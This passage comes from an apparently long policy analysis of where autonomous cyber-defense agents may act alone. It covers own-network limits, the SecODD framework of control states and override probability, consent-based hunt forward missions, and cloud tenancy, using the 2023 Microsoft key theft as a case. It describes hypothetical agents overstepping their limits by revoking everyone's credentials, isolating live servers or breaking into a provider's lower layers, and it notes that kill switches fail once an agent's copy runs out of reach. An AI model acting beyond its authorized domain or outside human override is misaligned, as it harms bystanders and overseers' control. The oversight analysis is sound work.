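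| The same, in a later account | 22,000 | No-IP, describing Microsoft's claim |
| Accused hostnames still active | A little more than 2,000 | No-IP's spokeswoman, to Krebs on Security |
| Hostnames offline | About 4 million, later nearly 5 million | No-IP's spokeswoman at first, then No-IP |
| Customers cut off | 1.8 million | No-IP |
| Customers affected, by Microsoft's account | "A number of" them | Boscovich, in an update on the settlement |

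By the spokeswoman's figures, Microsoft disrupted about 2,000 hostnames for every active malicious one. No-IP named one customer who could no longer check the cameras that let his aging father live with some independence. One reader who commented on No-IP's account, a business owner in the French Pyrenees, relied on the service for security cameras, so the Nevada court's order probably affected people well outside the United States.

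The case is mixed evidence against the own-network line. Microsoft was a private company acting on another company's domains, which the line would treat as outside. A judge had approved its plan to filter traffic, but this didn't prevent the harm because Microsoft's servers failed to carry out the plan. However, that failure happened on servers Microsoft ran, and it made the customers' cameras and computers unreachable without touching them. A ministry whose agent managed a shared naming service could do the same without changing any machine outside its control.

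No-IP maintains that its abuse team would have removed the malicious hostnames after an email or a call. That claim is hard to test, although according to the settlement, No-IP acted immediately once it had seen the evidence. If the claim is right, the useful check was the owner's cooperation, because it would have brought in the people who understood the system.

### Spillover and duties of care

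Physical defense can also cause harm across a border, and states have not given up borders because of it. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Poland and NATO concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defense missile fired during a Russian attack, although Ukraine disputed this. Afterward, Ukraine still had authority to defend its own airspace and still needed Poland's permission to operate in Polish airspace.

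The usual legal answer to spillover is a duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. A landowner can build a flood wall without asking everyone in the valley, but may have to pay if careless construction sends water into a neighbor's house. States have applied a similar idea to each other. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in Washington State, and awarded compensation. The smelter remained under Canadian authority, but the tribunal limited its emissions and required instruments to monitor them, so its operator could no longer ignore effects across the border.

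Supporters of the own-network line can adopt the same arrangement. The boundary would determine whose machines an agent may change, and a duty of care would govern how it changes them. This is a good answer to the claim that spillover makes boundaries incoherent, since effects cross nearly every useful boundary.

The smelter case is a weaker defense of letting an agent act freely inside the boundary. The arbitrators could study the smelter's fumes for years before setting limits, while an agent may have only a few seconds to act. As in the hospital case, compensation would also come too late. A duty of care would therefore have to restrict the agent before it acts, and some actions inside the network would need approval because of their effects outside it.

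The ministry's agent would face this problem when it blocked the 400 addresses used in the attack. To take reasonable care, it would have to estimate how many households share those addresses and what they might need from the ministry that night, but the firewall's records don't contain this information.

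## The case for limiting actions and permissions instead of places

Once a government lists hospital machines that an agent may not isolate without approval, and requires the agent to consider its effects on neighbors, location only partly determines what the agent may do alone. A third position drops location as the test and would instead consider what an action does and who has agreed to it. An agent could end a login session on any system whose owner had consented, but it would need approval to isolate a records server even in the state's own hospital. *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the tasks open to an agent and its operational boundaries as separate points on which experts differ.

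### An operating domain borrowed from driverless cars

Regulators of driverless cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the idea to defensive agents. An organization would write down a "Security ODD", the set of situations in which its agent may act:

ODD<sub>sec</sub> ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

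*A* stands for classes of asset, such as servers and accounts, *T* for periods of time, *D* for levels of data sensitivity and *P* for responses. The organization authorizes combinations of the four, so permission to isolate a test computer during a quiet period does not cover a payroll server, or the same computer during a software migration.

In the worked example, a company's agent may observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate single machines that are not doing live work for the company. Two people must approve isolating a customer-facing service. During maintenance, or when the agent lacks a current record of planned changes, it can only recommend actions. The agent can temporarily gain permission to isolate live systems if there are strong signs of ransomware and fresh proof that the relevant software is unaltered. This exception is useful but risky, because an attacker who could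 imitate ransomware might get the agent to shut down a service.

With this domain, the ministry's agent could not decide on its own to isolate the mail system, because 4,000 staff depend on it. The agent could end the attacker's session in the senior official's mailbox only if the ministry had authorized that in advance, because the mailbox probably holds sensitive data. The simplest version of the own-network limit permits both actions.

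Kang and colleagues also define four control states, which determine what a human must still be able to do.

| State | What the agent may do | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions | Decide on each one |
| Reversible | Act alone if staff can undo the action within a set time | Override the agent and undo its work |
| High-impact | Carry out serious actions that people authorized beforehand | Override within a time limit and review afterwards; two people approve changes to accounts or customer-facing systems |
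| Halt | Almost nothing | Trigger the halt through at least two independent channels |

They measure human oversight as a probability:

*P*<sub>int</sub>(*s*, *t*) = Pr[qualified override within *τ*<sub>O</sub> | *s*, *t*]

This is the chance that a qualified person could override the agent within the time limit *τ*<sub>O</sub>, given its state *s* and the time *t*. An organization would estimate it from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts and whether the override channel works. If the on-call engineer overrides the agent within the limit in 60 of 100 night drills, the night-time figure is about 0.6, even if the ministry's paperwork lists a supervisor for every hour. But the organization sets the limit itself, and an override that takes ten minutes is of little use against an action that does its damage within a minute.

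Kang and colleagues would authorize an agent only if its actions are bounded, interruptible, recoverable and reconstructable from evidence. They turn these properties into seven conditions that an auditor can check. The organization must:

- declare the agent's domain and its forbidden actions;
- arrange human authorization and timely review of high-impact actions;
- obtain independent tests, including trials in which the agent makes decisions that nobody carries out;
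- keep logs that reveal any tampering;
- install safety-critical updates by the supplier's deadline;
- rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule;
- report incidents at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Meeting the conditions would count as evidence of due care, without conferring legal immunity. After an incident, investigators would score how far the organization that deployed the agent must answer for the action:

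*L* = *α* · [action outside the domain] + *β* · (1 − *P*<sub>int</sub>) + *γ* · [a condition broken]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false, and policymakers choose the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. If every weight is 1, an action with a 0.9 chance of override and no broken condition scores 0.1 inside the domain and 1.1 outside it. The score does not include the amount of harm, so *L* helps to assign responsibility, but an agent can't use it to judge which action is safer.

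Kang and colleagues applied the framework on paper to two invented failures and did not test a working agent. In the first, an agent detects files being renamed in bulk on a critical server, suspects ransomware, isolates the server and freezes a service account (one used by software, not a person). The activity was an approved migration, and customers lose a service. The organization fails the check on the domain, which had left out the migration, but passes the checks on evidence, human override and recovery. In the second, clocks drift during maintenance and one-time login codes stop working. An agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes everyone's credentials, and a human learns of it only afterwards. Kang and colleagues would remove the agent's power to revoke everyone's credentials and have it use narrower measures, such as slowing login attempts or asking for extra proof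 of identity.

The exercise shows that the framework can assign blame after a failure, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents failures. In the migration case, three of the four checks passed and customers were still cut off.

### Hunt forward missions

SecODD assumes an organization defending systems it runs, so it offers little help with other people's machines. For those, the third position relies on permission, as does the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, which exempts work with the owner's consent from the rules for response actions. The best-developed example is the "hunt forward" mission, in which a US military team searches another country's networks for intruders at that country's request. U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber 101* describes these missions as "strictly defensive". They have become routine. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, counts more than 100 deployments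 to over 30 countries, with more than two dozen missions in 2025. Britain now sends similar teams to Europe and Asia, only with the host's agreement, according to SC Media UK's *UK military deploys cyber hunt forces to track adversaries overseas*.

The host's permission covers more than access to its networks. After Iranian attacks on Albania's government in 2022, an American team spent three months there. The Cyber National Mission Force's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) explains that such teams hunt only on networks that the partner has identified and opened to them, and take their findings home only with its permission. They also "do not mitigate threats on partner networks". In The Record's *Q&A with Gen. Hartman*, the force's commander, William Hartman, says that the Americans install their equipment by agreement and report what they find, and the partner makes the repairs.

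An agent could work under the same terms. A partner state might let it read the logs of two named networks for three months, without changing anything or copying data abroad. A limit at the state's own networks would require a human to approve each step, although the partner had asked for the work and it could do very little damage. But all these missions used human teams that mostly observed, so they are better evidence for letting an agent inspect a foreign network than for letting it repair one.

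### Limits on operations without consent

*Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021), which deals with operations whose targets have not consented, compares two espionage campaigns. Russian operators put a backdoor, a hidden way in, into software from the American company SolarWinds. Thousands of organizations installed it, but the operators disabled nearly all the backdoors without using them. Chinese government hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server program, to plant backdoors on every vulnerable server they could find. These backdoors had easily guessed passwords, which exposed tens of thousands of networks to ransomware gangs. Both campaigns took place on foreign machines, so a rule about places would treat them alike, even though the hackers' methods made the second more harmful.

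Adams and colleagues propose six norms for such work:

- test tools before use;
- avoid indiscriminate targeting;
- keep prohibited targets, such as medical devices, out of every stage of an operation, including the route to the target;
- constrain automation;
- keep criminals out of backdoors;
- require political authorization, technical oversight and logs for later review.

The norm on automation concerns worms, programs that copy themselves between computers. A worm should have clear limits on where it can spread, a kill switch that an operator can use at any time, and checks that stop it from running on prohibited targets. Adams and colleagues conclude that, in almost all cases, "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm."

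That conclusion does not carry over easily to today's agents. In 2021, making a worm smarter mostly meant writing more conditions in advance, which a tester could check one by one. An agent built around a language model chooses its own steps, and Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, warn that behavior becomes harder to predict and audit as autonomy grows. A more capable agent may be better at recognizing a hospital, but it also has more ways to reach one. The kill switch also works only while the operator can reach the software. The ministry can shut down an agent on its own servers, but it might lose contact with a copy running on a stranger's router.

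### The two rules compared

The table compares the simplest own-network line with a rule based on effects and consent.

| Action | Location and likely harm | Own-network line | Rule based on actions and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a public hospital's records server | Inside, harmful | Agent acts alone | Human approves |
| End one suspicious login session | Inside, harmless | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone |
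| Overload a command server that a hosting company shares among customers | Outside, harmful | Human approves | Human approves |
| Read logs on a partner's network at its invitation | Outside, harmless | Human approves | Agent acts alone, within the invitation |

The rules give different answers for the hospital server and the partner's logs. The action-based rule gives the better answer in both cases, so it is stronger on relevance. But the table is based on the assumption that somebody has already sorted the actions correctly into harmful and harmless.

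### Predicting and undoing effects

Bosch, Fransen and colleagues, in *Checkmate, cyber security?* (2023), a paper from the Dutch research organization TNO, show how much an agent would need to know to do the sorting itself. Their imagined defender, Athena, protects an energy company and weighs each response by its effects on the company, its suppliers and its customers. Athena would need an accurate, current model of the company's equipment and business processes, and some model of the outside services those depend on. Although they envision such a system, Bosch and colleagues still expect legal and technical constraints to confine autonomous active defense to an organization's own networks in most cases.

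People can do much of the prediction for an agent by classifying actions in advance, as SecODD requires. The agent then only has to check whether an action is on its list. Context is still a problem, because the same action can be harmless one day and disastrous during a migration the next. The agent would have to know about the migration, and in the hypothetical failure nobody had told it.

Experts apply the test of reversibility inconsistently, though it looks simpler than a test of harm. Baldoni's CEPA article treats revoking access as reversible, while Kang and colleagues put credential revocation in the high-impact tier. Kang and colleagues also contradict their own definition of that tier, which gives freezing a service account on a critical system as its example, because the agent in the migration case freezes such an account in the reversible tier. If they can put the same action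 in two tiers, two competent officials could also classify it differently, so the rule does badly on determinacy.

As in the hospital case, an action that is easy to undo can still do harm before anyone undoes it. Kang and colleagues measure recovery time only from the moment someone starts the rollback, so a wrongly isolated server that stays offline for three hours and then takes two minutes to restore has a recovery time of two minutes. Measuring from the moment the agent acts would be more useful. Yazdinejad and colleagues also suggest that autonomous measures lapse unless a human renews them, which would limit the damage from a mistake that nobody has noticed.

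### Consent and what outsiders can see

Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, one state's consent makes another state's act lawful only to the extent that the act "remains within the limits of that consent". An agent would need those limits in a form it could check, but the people who negotiate an invitation may prefer to leave them vague.

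The mission to Ukraine shows how quickly an agreement can fall out of date. A small team arrived in early December 2021 for a trip that members' families expected to last ten days. Its leader judged the plan inadequate and called in the rest of the team. Cyber National Mission Force's *Before the Invasion* (2022) describes the team as the force's largest to that date. In January, destructive attacks hit Ukrainian government networks, and the Americans began helping to analyze the malware, with Ukraine's approval to take samples home. People in the same room could renegotiate as the situation changed, but a software agent still working under December's terms would have had to either stop and request new permission in January or exceed those terms.

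An invitation can also be too broad a limit. RUSI's *Integrating Hunt Forward Operations for Enhanced UK Cyber Campaigning* argues that Britain should use hunt forward missions to gather intelligence and gain access for offensive operations. It acknowledges that a host's agreement to a defensive hunt does not cover using its networks as a staging ground, and proposes a written framework for what each host allows. Without one, an agent that could read a host's network might collect information that the host never meant to share for offensive operations.

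A government also can't always consent on everyone's behalf. According to a Just Security discussion of US military activity in Latin America, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks has proposed a "duty to inquire" whether a host's consent exceeds its own legal authority. A foreign minister could invite the agent to clean routers across the country without having any power over privately owned ones, so their owners might still object even though the government had agreed.

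Other states have trouble seeing any of this. Some hosts keep hunt forward missions confidential, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, so a third government that detects American software on a neighbor's network may not know whether the neighbor invited it. That government also can't inspect the agent's authorized domain or logs. Adams and colleagues try to choose norms that investigators can verify afterwards, for example by identifying the devices that hackers passed through. They would judge a state by its conduct over time, since one misfire proves little. But DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, finds no commonly accepted framework for what makes a cyberattack responsible.

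Limiting autonomous defense to a state's own networks works somewhat better here, because the affected state can detect a changed machine more easily than an agent's forecast of the effects. But it still can't tell whether a human approved the change.

### Using both limits

These weaknesses suggest a combined rule. An agent could act alone only if the action was on an approved list for that machine, time and data, and the state had permission to take it there. The state could presume permission on its own networks, but the list would still block dangerous actions. On other networks, the agent would have to show specific, current permission from someone entitled to give it.

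Some existing practice resembles this. US Army Cyber Command is training AI agents to work in the Army's part of the Defense Department's network, which is clearly inside the state's own networks, but it still does not let them act freely there. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and that humans check and retrain them before widening their permissions. The commander, Christopher Eubank, said that none had "strayed" so far, but the task force building them was formed only in April.

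In the ministry's case, the combined rule would let the agent end the attacker's session if the ministry had authorized that for sensitive mailboxes, and redirect the domestic routers' traffic if the internet provider's agreement covered this kind of attack. The agent would have to wait for the official before cleaning the routers, attacking the command server, or isolating the mail system. The delay in isolating the mail system would do the most harm, because the attacker could go on deleting the backup for twenty minutes. The ministry could limit that harm by authorizing a narrower action in advance, such as blocking all deletions from the backup for one hour, which would inconvenience hardly anyone. It would first have to settle whether it could presume permission to do this on a foreign company's computers, where the backup is stored.

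## Whether rented cloud systems count as a state's own

Whether the ministry may presume permission to lock its backup depends on what makes a system its own. Four possible criteria are location (where the equipment stands), ownership (who holds title to it), control (who can operate it) and permission (who has consented to the action). These criteria all lead to the same conclusion for a server in the ministry's basement, but not for a rented mail service.

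| Criterion | Answer for the ministry's live mail system |
|---|---|
| Location | Inside: the data center is in the ministry's own country |
| Ownership | Outside: a foreign company owns the equipment |
| Control | Split: the ministry runs the mailboxes, and the company runs everything beneath them |
| Permission | Inside for whatever the contract allows, outside for the rest |

The criteria contradict each other in this case, which is common because much government email now runs this way. A government could avoid the conflict by applying one criterion consistently. American official texts show that the US government has instead chosen different criteria for different purposes.

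### What US law and standards count as a government system

Federal security law mainly assigns responsibility. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of each agency to protect information systems "used or operated by an agency or by a contractor" on its behalf. The agency's security program must also cover systems that an outside source provides or manages. Location and ownership don't matter, so a company's server abroad counts if it does the agency's work. The ministry's rented mail system would therefore count as part of the state's own networks under this standard.

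The law treats responsibility for a system separately from the power to change it. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, the Department of Homeland Security may hunt for threats in most civilian agencies' systems without the agencies' authorization. To get a system changed, the secretary of homeland security normally issues an emergency directive to the head of the agency, who must then take lawful action on the system, even if another organization runs it. The secretary must use the least intrusive means possible and keep the directive in force only briefly. The directive may only protect the agency's information, or address risks to that information or to "that portion of an information system" run for the agency.

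If a directive would be too slow against an imminent threat, the secretary can authorize the use of the department's own intrusion detection and prevention tools, but may not delegate that decision. Congress therefore reserved one kind of urgent defensive action, well inside the government's systems, for a member of the cabinet. This is limited evidence against the assumption that action inside those systems needs no senior human, because the provision dates from 2015, covers one department acting on another's systems, and doesn't stop an agency from giving software wide powers over its own. The provision also shows that "the state" is many organizations, each with its own authority. Military and intelligence systems are largely exempt from these powers.

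For private companies, the law relies on ownership and permission. Under the U.S. Code (2024), a company may run a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on those of another organization, including a federal agency, with written consent. The definition excludes any measure that destroys or substantially harms a system "not owned by" the company or by someone who has consented. An agency could thus have to answer for a contractor's server that it doesn't own.

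Government engineers use another definition of a system's boundary. The *system boundary* entry in the official glossary of NIST, the standards institute, defines it as all the components that an official is to authorize for operation, excluding connected systems that have their own authorization. Rise8's *Policy*, a software company's guide to the authorization process, quotes NIST guidance that the components are "generally under the same direct management". That wording suggests that control determines what belongs inside the boundary, but "generally" allows exceptions, and the White House budget office gives agencies "significant flexibility" in drawing it.

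The list is fixed once an official signs it. Before that, two agencies could lawfully draw different boundaries around identical equipment. The signature means only that the official accepts the risk of using the system. It doesn't give anyone the right to alter the parts that belong to a supplier.

FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services for agencies, found the idea of a boundary awkward and proposed to drop it. *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025) explains that the term came from older systems, which often had a physical or logical edge to contain the flow of information. Using the same word for a cloud service and for an agency's system also caused confusion, because the agency's authorization of the service always covers additional equipment of its own. FedRAMP proposed to assess everything a provider manages that handles federal information or is likely to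 affect that information's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This includes staff and company policies as well as hardware and code.

FedRAMP issued a first version of the standard in May 2025 and kept the approach in the consolidated rules it launched in June 2026. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the provider identifies and documents the resources that meet the test. Already certified services must comply from January 2027, with a grace period until their next independent assessment. FedRAMP still uses the word "boundary", describing the aim as helping providers "define assessment boundaries".

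An inspector has to examine whatever could put the ministry's mail at risk, including the account of a provider's engineer who can alter the mail servers. The same scope would not work as a limit on an autonomous defensive agent. It would include that engineer's account, which the ministry has no right to disable. It would also exclude a mail app that the ministry installs and manages on its own phones, because FedRAMP doesn't assess such software.

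Legal terms often have different meanings for different purposes. A person can be resident in a country for tax but not for voting, for example. Each of these definitions works for its own purpose, whether that is assigning blame, limiting private companies, recording a decision or planning an inspection. But none was written to settle which machines software may change without permission, so a government that adopts the own-network limit can't rely on a definition it already has.

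### The stop rule of August 2026

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the presidential memorandum of August 12 that Baldoni cites, comes closest to an official limit on where cyber operators may act. It sets up a program in which vetted American companies spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems under government supervision, and officials must approve each operation in writing. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that the program does not license companies to hack back on their own initiative. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* adds that nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents, so the memorandum's limits may come to govern software as well as people.

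A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop the operation, carry out "minimization procedures" (in US surveillance practice, limits on keeping and sharing what it collected) and notify the government. The memorandum's examples of exceeding the limits are all cases of unintentional targeting, whether of a US person, a system "residing in the United States" or a system "under the control of" a US person. In US intelligence rules, US persons include citizens, permanent residents and most American companies.

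That sentence therefore contains three criteria: who the target is, location and control. Elsewhere in the same document, the White House adds ownership and permission as a fourth by defining surveillance operations as entering systems without authorization from the "owner or operator", or beyond the access they allowed. These criteria can conflict when a system is hosted in the cloud.

If a criminal gang rents a server in Virginia from an American cloud company, a participating company that targets the server by mistake has to stop, because the server is in the United States. If the gang moves to the same provider's data center in Frankfurt, the location test no longer applies, and whether the company has to stop depends on who controls the server. The American provider can switch it off or delete it, but the gang decides what it runs. The memorandum does not define control, so careful lawyers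 could disagree about whether the company has to stop.

Legal advice on the program leaves this question open. Wiley Rein's lawyers warn that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may still be a concern for cloud providers whose facilities criminals use. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, finds that the legal authorities the companies would work under are still unsettled.

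Even so, the stop rule copes with this ambiguity fairly well, because any one of its tests is enough to halt an operation. If *N* is the set of systems whose targeting would hit a US person, *L* the set located in the United States and *C* the set that US persons control, a company must stop in

*N* ∪ *L* ∪ *C*

which is every system that belongs to at least one of the sets. Adding a test can only make this protected area larger. A company that is unsure can stop, and the worst result is usually that a criminal server stays up a little longer.

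The own-network line has the opposite effect, because a system that counts as inside loses the protection of human approval. Joining the criteria with "or" would then be reckless. Every household router in the ministry's country would count as the state's own by location alone. A cautious government would want all four criteria to agree before it let an agent act freely:

*L* ∩ *O* ∩ *C* ∩ *P*

Here *L* is location in the state, *C* is control by the state, *O* is ownership and *P* is permission. This version is safe but leaves very little inside the boundary. The ministry's mail system fails the ownership criterion, so the agent would need approval even to end a suspicious login session. A government that had moved most of its computing to rented clouds would get almost none of the speed it wanted from the agent. Limiting the agent to the state's own networks can work in a cloud only if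 one criterion takes priority over the others.

### Who can act on each layer

Control looks like the best test of whether a system is a state's own, but control of a cloud system is divided. A provider builds its service in layers, starting with a building that has power and cooling and the physical computers in it. Above them, a virtualization layer divides each physical computer into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Unrelated tenants can share a processor, and the provider can move a virtual machine to different hardware while it is running. Applications such as mail programs run on the virtual machines, and people use accounts to reach the applications and their data.

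Providers call this division of work "shared responsibility", and where it falls depends on what the tenant rents. The ministry rents a finished mail service, but it could have rented bare virtual machines and run its own mail program on them.

| Layer | Who can change it in a finished mail service | Who can change it on rented virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Provider |
| Hardware | Provider | Provider |
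| Virtualization layer | Provider | Provider |
| Virtual machine | Provider | Tenant, for the software inside it |
| Application | Provider, apart from some settings | Tenant |
| Accounts | Tenant, through the provider's login system | Tenant |
| Data | Tenant, on the provider's storage | Tenant, on the provider's storage |

Even in the rows marked "tenant", the provider can suspend the whole service, and it may be able to read the data unless the tenant has encrypted it with keys the provider doesn't hold.

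Most of the actions the ministry's agent would take fall in the top layers. Ending the attacker's session changes only an account. The agent can't isolate the mail system by unplugging it from the network, as could be done with a server in the basement, but it can refuse all sign-ins. This locks out the 4,000 staff while the provider's machines keep running and other tenants are unaffected. If the service includes a lock against deletion, the agent can apply it to the ministry's backup without affecting anyone else's.

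To block the 400 addresses, the agent has to use an access rule in the ministry's tenancy, the part of the service set aside for that customer. Blocking them at the firewall in the ministry's offices would not protect the mail, because the attacker connects from the hijacked routers straight to the provider's data center. A rule that covers only the mail would also let households at those addresses keep using the ministry's public website.

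The provider controls other useful steps. Taking a physical server offline to examine it could interrupt every tenant on it, and copying its disks could expose the tenants' files. Only the provider can repair the virtualization layer or read its own internal logs. The ministry's official has no more power over these steps than the agent does, so the official's approval would not let the agent take them.

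A very capable agent might still find a flaw that let it into those lower layers. It would then be breaking into the ministry's own supplier and could reach other customers' data. An instruction to defend "the ministry's mail system" would not clearly forbid this, which is a practical reason to name the layers in the agent's orders.

The separation between tenants also supports the own-network limit in one respect, because providers design tenancies so that one customer's settings don't affect another's. An action that stays within a tenancy is therefore less likely to harm strangers through shared equipment than the substation's isolation or Microsoft's handling of the No-IP domains was. The people most at risk are the ministry's own staff and the people who depend on them.

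### The stolen signing key

In 2023, an attack on Microsoft's mail service showed the limits of what a tenant can do. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, interviewed Microsoft, its competitors and several of the victims for its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The review describes how a group linked to China read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

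When someone signs in to such a service, the provider's login system issues a token, a digital pass that the mail system accepts in place of a password. The login system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail system checks the signature. Anyone with the key can make tokens for accounts without knowing their passwords. The attackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. A flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let them use the consumer key to open company and government mail too. Together, the key and the flaw gave them access to nearly any account on the service, anywhere in the world.

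The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. On June 15 its security team saw odd access to its mail, and the next day a detection rule that the department had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. State called Microsoft on June 16. The Cyber Safety Review Board says that Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on June 24 but discovered the forged tokens on June 26, so the exact order of events is unclear. If the June 24 date is right, Microsoft invalidated the key eight days after State's call.

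An autonomous agent at the State Department might have alerted Microsoft within minutes of the first signs, instead of a day later. It could also have suspended mailboxes, as the Commerce Department's staff did once they learned of the breach. But resetting passwords or ending sessions would not have kept the intruders out, because they could sign new tokens. Only Microsoft could revoke the key, correct the flaw and identify most of the other victims. A twenty-minute wait for an official's approval is trivial compared with those eight days. Much of the delay came from diagnosis, which no permission given to the tenant's agent could have sped up.

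State and Commerce were legally responsible for these mail systems, but an emergency directive would have done little to help because it would have gone to an agency head who could not revoke the key. The key also served customers worldwide, so it is hard to see it as "that portion" of a system that ran for the agency.

The breach also weakens the argument that defenders know their own networks best. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had used infected devices or stolen credentials. On its advice, Britain's NCSC suspected that they were taking tokens from phones and similar devices, and spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as possible. The theory was wrong, and an agent working from the same advice could have locked hundreds of officials out of phones that were clearly inside the government's own networks and achieved nothing. Victims without the premium license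 couldn't check the theory against older records, because Microsoft had not kept the detailed logs for them.

There are good reasons not to give tenants power over such a key. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to that process. One tenant's agent, acting on a false alarm, could have cut off many other people. So it makes sense that the ministry's agent should have to ask before acting on the key. But the own-network limit has the agent ask a ministry official, when the decision belongs to the provider.

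Tenants may not always be this helpless. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and found that other providers had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. A better-run provider will have fewer such failures, but any shared login system has parts that all the tenants depend on and none of them can repair.

Another awkward case for the four criteria is a virtual machine that the attackers rented from an American hosting company and used for part of their work. The machine was in the United States, but the government neither owned nor ran it and had no standing permission to enter it. Investigators served the company with a legal order and by June 21 had a copy of the machine's disk, which gave them valuable evidence. The government could compel the company through a court because the machine was in the United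 States, but that location did not make the machine one of the government's own systems.

### What a tenant's credentials control

The most promising fix is to define the state's own systems as whatever it can lawfully control with its credentials. An agent could then act autonomously on anything it can change through accounts that a provider has issued to the state, as long as its purpose is one the contract allows. Baldoni's version is close to this.

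This version is the best for a machine to apply. A cloud platform keeps a record of what each account may do and checks every command against it, so the agent can look up whether an action is allowed before it acts, without knowing where the servers are or who owns them. The rule also suits zero trust, because the agent's authority doesn't depend on where it is running. For the ministry's email, the rule clearly puts the mailboxes, access rules and backup settings inside the boundary, and the servers and signing key outside it.

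"Lawfully" is hard to apply because the platform records an account's permissions but not whether its holder is legally entitled to use them. If a reorganization has left the ministry's administrator with access to the police's mailboxes, the platform will accept the agent's commands there, although nobody meant to allow them. A government can avoid this by giving the agent its own account, with only the powers that its lawyers and engineers have checked. The agent's permissions will then match its legal authority, but only if people keep them up to date.

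Credentials can also change during an attack. The intruder in the ministry's case holds an administrator's stolen password and may be able to remove the agent's powers. The area in which the agent may act would then shrink when the ministry most needed the agent. An emergency account that ordinary administrators can't alter would reduce this risk, though it would also be valuable to any attacker who stole it.

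More seriously, the rule no longer describes a network. The internet provider in the invented case has given the agent a way to redirect traffic from the 90 domestic routers. If the agent has an account for this and a contract allows it, the redirection counts as inside the state's own networks under the credentials test, even though it changes where strangers' data goes. Supporters may accept that result because the provider has agreed to it, but they are then defending a rule about permission, much like the combined rule for actions and consent, and the phrase "own networks" adds little to it.

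The credentials test, like the simplest own-network boundary, would need a list of approved actions, because the ministry, as a tenant, can delete every mailbox.

The test doesn't settle which part of the state may act, either. The State Department's credentials gave it no access to Commerce's mail, and according to Microsoft's first reports, the intruders took data from Commerce on June 21, five days after State raised the alarm. A single agent serving the whole government could have searched both departments at once, but it would have needed accounts in every agency, and anyone who hijacked it could have used those accounts. Separate agents that share warnings would be slower but would limit the damage from one bad decision.

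Finally, a rule whose only options are acting alone or asking an official does not cover the provider's layers, so the ministry needs an arrangement with the provider before any attack. The contract could list signals that would prompt the provider's own staff or software to immediately preserve its logs, freeze deletions or cut off a suspicious virtual machine. Baldoni's proposal for hosting companies covers runaway agents, and this would extend it to ordinary intrusions. CSIS notes that some large companies already act against criminals within their own infrastructure, and American law already provides for written consent to defensive measures on federal systems. But according to Wiley Rein's lawyers, Congress has extended the 2015 act behind that law only temporarily, so it is not a secure foundation.

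Such a contract would have helped only partly in 2023. Microsoft could have turned over records sooner, and perhaps kept better ones. But for about ten days it was wrong about how the intruders got in, and a promise to revoke compromised keys quickly would have helped little until Microsoft knew that the key was compromised.

The ministry's backup is an easier case. If the agent's account can set the deletion lock, the ministry can authorize that in advance, even though it owns none of the disks. The only difficulty the credentials test leaves unresolved is that the disks are in another country, subject to its courts and police.

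## Whether data and servers held abroad are inside or outside

Under the credentials test, the ministry's foreign backup is inside the state's own networks. International law starts from territory, so the host country's government has authority over the building, the disks and the company that runs them. Where the two approaches differ, an agent could stay within the state's own networks, as the credentials test defines them, and still cause a dispute with another state.

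### Intervention and sovereignty

The prohibition of intervention and the duty to respect sovereignty are the two rules that matter most when a state changes a computer in another country. Schmitt (2020) writes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that cyber operations are more likely to break these than any other rules.

Governments agree that the prohibition of intervention applies online. The International Court of Justice set out the prohibition's two elements in 1986, in a case about US support for rebels in Nicaragua. The act must concern something a state may decide freely, such as its elections or foreign policy, and it must be coercive. False stories spread before an election only influence voters, who can still choose, whereas altering the vote count takes that choice away.

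A defensive agent will rarely break the rule against intervention. If the ministry's agent shut down the attacker's command server, the state where the server is located would not have to change any policy. Schmitt adds that hostile operations abroad are not among the matters a state may decide freely, so stopping them is not normally intervention.

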